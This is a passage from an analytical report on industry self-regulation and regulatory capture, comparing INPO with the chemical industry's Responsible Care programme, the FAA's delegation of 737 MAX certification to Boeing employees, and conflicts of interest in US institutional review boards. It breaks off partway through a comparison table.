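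These studies do not rule out a small benefit, and serious accidents are so rare that even a useful reduction could go undetected. Certification also had less to add by the 2000s, because the law required non-members to do much of the same work. According to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Still, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had warned against relying on programmes without outside certification, and the later studies suggest that adding it is not enough if auditors check procedures instead of results.

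### Peach Bottom

No comparable statistics exist for INPO, so its reputation rests mainly on cases such as Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. According to Rees, INPO repeatedly criticised the plant during the 1980s and pressed the company's senior managers to improve it, with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

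The company drew up a recovery plan, which INPO considered inadequate because it blamed the operators too much and senior management too little. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that its corporate culture needed major changes, and he made sure the board of directors saw the criticism. By that spring, the company's chairman and president were both leaving. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989 under new management.

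The case shows that a self-regulatory body can help force out the leaders of one of its members, which Responsible Care never came close to doing. But years of private criticism had failed before the NRC closed the plant. The closure cost the company money every day and gave its directors a reason to listen, and INPO gave them an expert judgement from within the industry that their executives were the problem. People who lived near the plant had not known about INPO's earlier warnings.

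### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through some 15 centimetres of steel over several years, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water.

INPO evaluates plants about every two years, so its teams must have visited while the corrosion was under way, but they did not get the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to find and repair it. The visits could have failed because evaluators looked mainly at how people worked and not at the reactor lid, or because they trusted a company with a good record. The public could not judge which explanation was right because the reports were confidential.

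The NRC did no better. Its staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The company's nuclear subsidiary had also made false statements to the NRC about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million over them. Davis-Besse is evidence that INPO and a strong regulator can miss the same danger if both depend on what the operator tells them.

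One near miss does not prove that INPO is ineffective, and American nuclear plants did become much more reliable in the two decades after Three Mile Island. It is hard to tell how much of this to credit to INPO, because over the same period the NRC tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning and kept its own inspectors at every plant. Utilities also gained experience, and they earned more when their reactors ran without interruption.

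Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their working paper that researchers struggle to measure the effect of self-regulation programmes when almost every firm joins at the same time. Researchers studying Responsible Care could compare its members with chemical firms that had not joined. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, however. This full membership probably helped INPO to work, but it left no comparison group, so INPO's effect is very hard to measure.

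### Why the results might differ

Rees traced INPO's origins to a sense of shared fate. The title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*, comes from INPO's founding chairman, whom Barnett and King quote as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." If an accident at one reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them, each utility had reason to care how the others ran theirs.

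Barnett and King tested this idea in the chemical industry. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had killed or injured someone, and measured how other chemical firms' share prices changed over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards.

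Accidents at one chemical firm therefore hurt the others too, and Responsible Care seems to have reduced that harm. The change came from accidents at member firms, which did less damage than before to the rest of the industry, members and non-members alike. Barnett and King suggest that better communication was the reason, since members opened their plants to visitors, talked to local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies. Investors may also have thought that members' plants were safer, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study suggests they were.

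Both industries had this motive, so it cannot by itself explain why INPO became the stricter body, but it may have worked differently in each. King and Lenox observe that overfishing hurts fishermen directly, while pollution hurts a chemical firm mainly through its reputation, which the firm can protect by changing perceptions instead of emissions. A utility can lose its own reactor in an accident, as the owner of Three Mile Island did, and cannot recover that loss through good publicity.

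King and Lenox attribute the disappointing results of Responsible Care mainly to its lack of sanctions. INPO fits that explanation because it could sanction operators through embarrassing grades and higher insurance costs. The explanation also fits certification, which brought outside scrutiny but no penalty for high emissions, and changed little. But nobody has compared similar bodies with and without sanctions, and at Peach Bottom INPO's sanctions were not enough.

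Competition has less support as an explanation. For most of INPO's early history, state regulators set utilities' prices and each utility had its own territory, so a utility lost little by helping another improve. Chemical firms compete for the same customers. But about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power on the open market, mostly around 2000, and Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not deteriorate afterwards and that some measures of it improved. Low competition may have helped utilities to found INPO, but safety did not depend on competition staying low.

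Peach Bottom is more direct evidence that a public regulator matters. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the threat of NRC action works much like the threat in Van Koten and Ortmann's model. The EPA regulated the chemical industry too, but many of the emissions that Responsible Care was supposed to reduce were legal. A chemical firm could therefore ignore the pollution code without breaking the law, while a utility that ignored INPO risked attention from an agency that could close its plant.

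The evidence only modestly favours sanctions backed by a regulator, because it comes from two industries that differed in several ways. INPO also had far fewer members to monitor than the chemical association, and they all ran similar reactors.

### The offshore drilling copy

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute alongside stronger government regulation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran present Responsible Care as the model for this proposal in their slides, but *Deep Water*, the commission's report, discusses INPO at length as an example to learn from.

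The commission recognized that copying the model would be difficult because oil companies compete with one another, guard their technology and use many different rigs and contractors. It also warned against letting the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, run the new body, because the institute lobbies for the industry and that role had weakened its safety standards.

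In 2011 the offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. Members agree to have accredited auditors examine their safety management systems, and the Center collects data on incidents and shares lessons from them. It has no equivalent of INPO's annual meeting, where chief executives see one another's grades, or of the insurer that uses those grades to set premiums. Because the Center is part of a trade association and arranges audits of management systems, it is closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than to INPO.

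## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

INPO could embarrass a nuclear operator, but only a government agency could order a reactor to shut down. American aviation goes further by letting a manufacturer's own employees make many of the regulator's decisions, an arrangement called delegated authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new airliner meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could make such findings on the FAA's behalf. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

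### How the FAA delegates

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate that allows the manufacturer to build copies, and an airworthiness certificate confirming that the finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. Federal law lets the FAA delegate work on all three, but the agency remains responsible for the result.

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, but it changed how it does so in 2005. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the main public investigation of the aircraft, describes both systems. Under the old system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with an FAA supervisor. Under the new system, Organization Designation Authorization,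 the FAA authorises a company. An experienced company such as Boeing then chooses its own "authorised representatives" with little FAA involvement.

Boeing also pays and supervises these representatives. Like members of a university's research ethics board, they judge the work of fellow employees. Their questions and concerns went to the FAA through Boeing managers and advisers, partly because FAA engineers had been receiving too many enquiries. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, a check he believed was gone.

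The FAA delegates mainly because it has few engineers. After the crashes it commissioned a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found that the office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior. That is one engineer for about every 63 representatives. An engineer working 2,000 hours a year on oversight alone could have given each representative about four days a year, and these engineers also had certification work to do.

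The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

### MCAS, from engineer to approval

Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, and their position, made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS pushes the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. The original version relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

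Boeing had an early warning about MCAS in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee identified four authorised representatives who knew about the test, and found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

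In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees met to decide how to describe the MCAS software. They worried that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the MAX programme's main goals was that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training. The group decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

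Other representatives raised concerns within Boeing, but the FAA did not hear of them. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. His colleagues largely dismissed the question, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with the one-sensor design. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activations, a representative questioned whether airline pilots could cope with them. Boeing reviewed the matter, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

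Between these two episodes, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. In March 2016 the programme's general manager and chief engineer approved a redesign that let it move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

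FAA test pilots in Seattle knew of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other FAA offices. The office that supervised Boeing's representatives had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated that review to them. Boeing did not update its certification plans or notify that office when the software changed. The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

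Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS, and that it had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers and called it new. The committee accepted that regulators knew about MCAS, which is technically part of the speed trim system. But regulators also needed to know how far it could move the stabiliser and what would happen if its sensor failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists with all the details would probably have examined MCAS separately, and would then probably have seen that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

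The representatives sometimes broke no rule by staying silent. They had no general duty to pass on concerns, and Boeing's procedures limited their direct contact with the FAA to narrow technical questions. If a colleague explained a problem away, a representative could drop it without formally doing anything wrong.

### Evidence of pressure

Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while certification of the MAX was at its busiest, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who answered, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's report describes the 39% in one passage as having experienced undue pressure and in another as having perceived potential pressure, which is a weaker claim. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not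 regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

FAA employees also complained of pressure. Between October 2019 and February 2020, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed all 7,147 members of the agency's aviation safety staff, and 1,814 replied. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents said that external pressure, for instance from industry, got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". However, 69% of all respondents felt comfortable reporting safety concerns. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and the MAX was grounded and in the news at the time, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

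Both surveys measure what people felt, and neither links a threat to a particular decision. The FAA's own enforcement cases are stronger evidence of a conflict of interest. By 2015 the agency was pursuing 13 investigations of Boeing, which found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing the company instead. Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. It also agreed that the two most senior people in its certification unit would not advocate for Boeing.

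The FAA therefore knew about the problem more than a year before it approved the MAX, but still left Boeing with most of the certification tasks. In February 2017, a month before the approval, three unions with members at the FAA warned the agency that its Boeing office was focused on meeting the company's certification needs. They also argued that it was against human nature to expect a profit-making company always to judge its own compliance correctly.

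The FAA could remove representatives who failed in their duties, but it seldom did. In one case under the older system, more than three years passed between the agency's first concerns about an engineer's work and its refusal to renew his appointment.

### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers because the manufacturers' engineers know the product best. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post, puts the numbers at roughly 400 FAA certification engineers and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Even a much larger FAA would depend on the company for test data and design details. The agency would also have to compete with manufacturers for specialists, and those it hired would lose touch with the newest designs.

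Supporters can also cite an excellent safety record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, while the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation caused the improvement. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the death rate, and many of the aircraft in service had won approval before 2005. The figures cover only American carriers, so they leave out the 346 people who died in Indonesian and Ethiopian airline crashes of a model the FAA had certified.

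The House committee investigated only Boeing's unit, so its findings are weak evidence about other manufacturers. Boeing may have been unusual, because the FAA had let its unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans from the start, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think this was a widespread practice elsewhere. Much of the committee's criticism also concerns the 2005 changes, which let Boeing choose the representatives and put its managers between them and the FAA. A regulator could reverse both changes and still delegate certification work.

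### Capture or poor information

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture. The Transportation Department's inspector general put more weight on the FAA's lack of information. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general's 2021 audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model. It also found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

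The FAA's own staff seem to have failed to act on MCAS mostly because they were poorly informed, not because they knowingly let it pass. The officials who removed MCAS from the manual did not know how powerful it had become. The FAA's test pilots did know, but they seem to have failed to pass it on rather than kept quiet for Boeing's sake. Boeing employees deliberately caused part of this ignorance by describing MCAS in a way meant to attract less scrutiny.

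If the authorised representatives count as part of the regulator, as they legally did, then the regulator knew about the slow pilot response and the weakness of relying on a single sensor, and it approved the design. The clearest case involves an alert that tells pilots when the two angle sensors disagree. The approved design required the alert, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. In 2017 a representative learned of this and did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft. Even here, nobody has established whether the representative kept quiet under pressure, out of loyalty, or because the alert seemed unimportant, since Boeing did not class it as critical to safety.

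Decisions by senior FAA managers look more like capture, because these managers had their experts' advice and the power to follow it. The committee reports that they overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing on protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and on lightning protection for the 787.

The 787's lithium batteries are a similar case. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which decided against it. The FAA grounded the aircraft after two battery incidents in January 2013 and then required a steel container. Much of this evidence comes from specialists who lost the argument, and managers may sometimes have had sound engineering reasons, though the battery decision turned out badly.

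Industry also helped to decide how much the FAA would delegate. In 2012 Congress told the agency to work with industry on improving certification. The resulting committee was co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme, and its recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. This was not improper, because Congress had asked for industry's involvement, but it means that the shortage of FAA staff is not an explanation entirely separate from capture. A regulator that delegates more work than it can supervise will be badly informed, and here the regulated companies had asked it to delegate more.

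### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but made it illegal for supervisors at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning members other duties that conflict with their certification work.

The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects for its unit. This reverses a change that the inspector general criticised as early as 2011 for greatly reducing the FAA's role in approving individuals. Manufacturers also may not forbid unit members to contact FAA staff directly.

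A right to speak might not have brought the MCAS concerns to the FAA, because some representatives seem to have accepted their colleagues' answers. The law therefore also requires the manufacturer to disclose safety-critical information, including the workings and possible failures of any system that moves the controls without the pilots' command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about human reactions, which would have included the four-second assumption.

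Under these rules, Boeing still pays the representatives. The law required an expert panel, with members from the FAA, unions, universities and industry, to examine the effect of this. Its February 2024 report drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Interviewees, including members of the certification unit, doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect people from retaliation.

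Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) reproduces the panel's finding that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the unit's management. But the company could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. A ban on threats does little to prevent this kind of retaliation, because a manager can easily justify a small pay rise on other grounds.

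In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing. The Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, acknowledged steps against undue pressure but found it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's ODA unit.

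### What the FAA took back and returned

After the crashes, the FAA withdrew only part of the authority it had delegated to Boeing's unit. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. FAA employees then made the final check on each aircraft. MCAS was a design fault, however, and a correctly built aircraft can pass this check even if its design is dangerous.

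View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to return certification authority to Boeing in August 2023, and that the inspector general later found they had used no objective criteria. Problems in 737 inspections were increasing at the time, and the decision on the 787 was based on three inspections. If this account is right, the FAA was willing to trust Boeing again with very little evidence, even after two crashes.

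In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the plan stalled. FAA employees were issuing all the MAX certificates at the time, so government certification had not prevented the fault either. An inspector at the end of the line can miss earlier mistakes that are hidden behind parts installed later.

The FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years in May 2025. Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft from 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026). On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) said that eight months of data showed comparable findings on production quality in Boeing's weeks and the agency's. Boeing regained the authority for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July.

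Alternating weeks are a better test than three inspections because both sides checked the same models from the same production lines. The announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the FAA would have noticed. Boeing's inspectors also knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they may become less strict now that the comparison is over. The FAA says that it will keep inspecting and auditing Boeing's production system, and that its inspectors will spend more time looking for risks earlier in manufacturing.

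The comparison covered finished aircraft and did not test how Boeing's representatives handle a doubtful design. According to View from the Wing, Boeing still cannot approve the designs of the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 on its own.

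## Research ethics boards inside universities and hospitals

In the United States, a researcher who wants to test a drug on volunteers generally needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether a study protects its participants. The researcher's own university or hospital often runs the board and employs most of its members. These members judge work that brings their employer money, as do the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. But if an IRB refuses a study, the institution is not allowed to overrule it.

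Congress made institutional review boards (IRBs) a condition of federal research funding in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors had for decades withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis in a study at Tuskegee. About 2,300 boards were active in April 2021, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Universities ran 56% of them. Only 2% were independent boards, which charge for their reviews and belong to no institution that conducts or sponsors research.

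### What the federal rules require

Two similar sets of federal rules govern IRBs. The Common Rule covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies fund or conduct. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. A privately funded trial of a new surgical technique may fall under neither.

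A board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. To approve a study that carries more than minimal risk, a majority of members, including a non-scientist, must meet. On the smallest permitted board, three members can therefore decide without the outside member. The outside member could also be someone who works at another hospital that runs trials, rather than a member of the general public.

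A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but must otherwise stay out of the review. The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it, and it reviews riskier studies again at least once a year. It can also suspend or end its approval if researchers ignore its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study the board has approved but may not allow one it has refused.

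### The undercover test of 2009

GAO investigators spent about a year testing whether they could get a dangerous study approved, an operation Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. They invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. They wrote a deliberately vague protocol, or study plan, for a device that matched several of the FDA's examples of significant risk. They sent it to three independent boards, chosen because their initial paperwork was less demanding than other boards'.

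One board, which ProPublica identified as the Colorado company Coast IRB, approved the study unanimously after asking for minor edits, such as a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read. Coast described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and Coast accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. The protocol also mentioned animal tests, but Coast never asked for the results.

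The other two boards refused. The Entrepreneurial Medicine blog post *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012) identifies them as Argus IRB of Arizona and Fox IRB of Illinois. Neither questioned the forged medical licence, but one asked for the animal results and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators could not invent convincing answers, so they withdrew. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

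In a separate test, the investigators created a fake IRB with fictitious officials and a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it documents for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. HHS officials said they did not check whether such submissions were true; three employees were handling about 600 of them a month.

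The test covered only three boards, chosen for their light paperwork, so it cannot be used to estimate how often boards approve dangerous studies. All three were independent, so it is also weak evidence about university boards. Nor is it evidence of capture, since Coast's members may have read the protocol carelessly. However, Coast advertised the speed of its reviews, and its standards affected many people because it had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies. After the test became public, Coast agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

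### Members with ties to industry

*Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006) reports the first round of a survey by Eric Campbell and his colleagues on university and hospital board members' links with drug and device companies. They sent it to a random sample of 893 members at 100 institutions, and 67.2% responded. Of the respondents, 36% had had at least one relationship with industry, such as consulting or paid speaking, in the previous year.

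Such a tie does not by itself break a rule, but it creates a conflict when the member's board reviews a study sponsored by that company or a competitor. This had happened to 78 respondents, of whom 57.7% said they always disclosed the relationship to the board and 23.1% said they never did. Of the 62 who were voting members, about 12 said they always voted on such studies.

Campbell also worked on the second survey, which repeated the questions in 2014 at 115 research-intensive medical schools and hospitals. Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues (2015) reported the results in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members*. The survey went to 1,016 board members, and 68.5% responded, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site. The figures below adjust for other factors, so those for 2005 differ slightly from the first paper's.

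| Board members who | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a relationship with industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Thought a colleague had not properly disclosed one | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Always disclosed a conflict, among those who had one | 54.9% | 80.0% |

The fall in industry relationships could be due to chance, but the other three changes are statistically significant. The share of conflicted members who voted anyway, which GAO reports was 25% in 2014, did not change significantly.

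Disclosure thus improved more than recusal, even though the rules require recusal. The true figures may be worse, since members who break the rule have a reason not to admit it. But members who vote despite a conflict are not necessarily lenient, and neither survey compared their decisions with those of other members. Vogeli and colleagues also found signs of bias against industry in how members presented studies to their boards, so companies cannot assume that boards will favor them.

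Recusal also does little to reduce cultural capture, because most faculty members who sit on IRBs are researchers themselves. In an earlier survey of medical school faculty, sponsored by the Commonwealth Fund, 94% of those who had served on an IRB had recently conducted research.

### Pressures on inside boards and commercial boards

A university board depends on an institution that wants research income, and its members are mostly volunteers who will have to keep working with the researchers whose studies they reject. Members of an independent board don't work with the researchers they review, but the board's clients can take their next study elsewhere. Some of the companies that run independent boards also sell sponsors advice on designing trials, and some have investors who also own shares in the sponsors.

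Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules require boards to manage these organisational conflicts, but ten of the 11 boards that GAO interviewed had procedures for doing so. Five of the six independent boards kept people involved in the company's business operations off the board, and four of the five inside boards did the same with people who raised research funds. Some experts told GAO there was a lack of evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

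Boards inside universities and hospitals can want clients too. In *Members of the Same Club*, an interview study, the director of one board said drug companies would "throw more research at you if you have a proven track record" of fast reviews. He thought everyone benefited as long as quality did not suffer.

Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott argue in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. An opposing contributor to the same debate replies that no data link a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews. Later FDA inspections provide a little evidence. From 2010 to 2021, 7% of inspections of independent boards found violations serious enough for official action, compared with 4% of all inspections. But the FDA does not choose boards at random, and the faults it cited most often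 were poor minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence of whether a board protects research participants.

### How the choice of reviewer can cause capture

Sponsors who can choose their reviewer can make oversight more lenient even if no board lowers its standards. In a hypothetical example, two commercial boards each have 100 clients, and every client submits one study a year. The strict board refuses 20% of studies and the lenient board refuses 5%. Each refused client takes its next study to the other board. In the first year, the strict board loses 20 clients and gains 5. It keeps shrinking until both boards lose the same number each year, which happens when the strict board has 40 clients and the lenient board has 160. Together they then refuse 16 of 200 studies a year, down from 25. If the strict board's owners relax its standards to win clients back, the number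 of refusals falls further.

Sponsors may have reasons to prefer a careful reviewer, such as fear of lawsuits or of the FDA questioning their trial. But researchers do sometimes shop for a board, as people interviewed for *Members of the Same Club* acknowledged, though some of them thought it did no harm. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, shopping would lead to capture if sponsors repeatedly sought leniency and boards adapted to please them. Choosing a board because it meets daily rather than monthly would not count. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a sponsor wants leniency or speed, because a lenient board is usually also fast.

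Federal policy has made it easier to choose an outside board. In 2006 the FDA recommended that trials with several sites use a single board instead of one at each site, and since 2020 HHS has required this for much of the research it supports. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for that research, also made clear that an institution would not be liable for an outside board's violations. This removed one reason to choose a strict board.

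GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of drug research in FDA records in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have held back university boards in 2020 and 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or roughly 44% of the total. This concentration does not necessarily make capture more likely, because a board with thousands of clients depends less on any one of them. But a large sponsor that dislikes a board's decisions can still turn to another large board.

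Senator Warren's office (2023) said the private equity takeover had made conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight worse. This claim goes further than GAO's evidence, which on this point came mostly from interviews. Many of the experts worried that investors would favour speed over safety, but interviewees also credited private equity with better-trained staff.

### The complaint that boards are too slow

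Many researchers complain instead that IRBs delay harmless studies. According to a RAND study that GAO cites, the average time from submission to approval for studies that needed a full board meeting in 2017 and 2018 ranged from about 25 days at government boards to 44 days at university boards. In GAO's own small sample, two independent boards took about 3 weeks and two in-house boards took about 18 weeks.

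Some of the extra time has little to do with protecting subjects. Volunteer boards meet less often, and some try to improve a study's design when their task is to decide whether it is acceptable. Delay can harm patients if it keeps a useful treatment from them.

Conflicts of interest can hinder research as well as help it. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a case study of research on exposure to toxic chemicals, warns about reviews by a state health department that has a stake in the results. The department may have to act if a study finds contamination, which gives it a reason to raise difficulties during the review.

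A 1996 GAO report described protecting subjects and reducing the burden on researchers as aims that sometimes compete. According to Kutz, the report also found that some boards spent only a minute or two on each review. When HHS and other agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they responded to the complaint about burden by exempting more kinds of low-risk research from review and ending yearly re-review for many minimal-risk studies.

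### Why nobody can say how well the boards work

Approval rates do not measure how well a board protects research participants. A board might approve nearly everything because it is lax, because researchers have learned to submit careful plans, or because it requires changes to weak studies before approving them. Waiting times do not measure protection either, since a study can sit for months without anyone reading it closely.

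Injuries to subjects seem a more direct measure of how well a board protects them, but a board that reviews cancer drugs will see more injuries than one that reviews questionnaires. The sponsor, the researchers and the hospital also affect safety. HHS considered a national database of injuries and other adverse events, which officials thought could help compare boards. It dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such figures would be valid.

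The undercover test avoided this problem because the investigators designed a study that no competent board should approve. Regulators could send boards more invented studies, but these would test only cases with an obvious answer. In a trial from 2004 to 2009, researchers at 22 sites gave premature babies higher or lower levels of oxygen, all within accepted guidelines, to see which better prevented a blinding eye disease. Babies in the lower-oxygen group developed the disease less often but died more often.

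OHRP concluded in 2013 that the IRB at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including death. It then put enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". It had not finished the guidance by January 2023, which made it hard to judge whether boards were meeting the standard.

The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that neither the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) nor the FDA had assessed how effectively institutional review boards protect research participants. Official bodies had been urging the Department of Health and Human Services to find ways of doing so since 1998. Both agencies checked only whether boards followed the rules, and they seldom inspected them. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP averaged seven, covering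 less than 1% of the boards OHRP oversaw. OHRP did not complete its first routine inspection of an independent board until 2022.

The agencies decided where to inspect based on how much research each board reviewed, but they did not even have reliable figures for this. One organisation with eight boards had reported the combined total for each of them, so every board appeared to review all eight boards' studies. Private accreditation does not fill the gap. Like the auditors of Responsible Care, the accreditor checks procedures. It examines policies and interviews staff but does not audit the boards' decisions.

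By December 2025, according to updates published with GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), HHS had consulted an advisory committee and held a public meeting on four ways to measure effectiveness, but had adopted none. GAO still closed its recommendation on this as implemented, because HHS had done the consulting GAO asked for.

The FDA made more progress on inspections. In 2024 it found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years, with no fixed schedule for other boards. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times what the FDA can manage. OHRP was still working on a better way to choose which boards to inspect, and said staff cuts were slowing it down.

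## Which institutional designs have limited capture

On paper, a university's ethics board is hard to capture, but nobody has measured how much its safeguards protect research subjects. The other cases are hard to learn from because the bodies differ in many ways at once.

| Body | Who sits on it? | Who pays for it? | What can it see? | What can it impose? | What does it publish? | Who can overrule or replace it? |
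|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery councils | Mostly fishing interests, with state and federal officials | Congress | Government surveys and catch records | Catch limits, closures, gear rules | Management plans | NMFS, which seldom rejects a plan |
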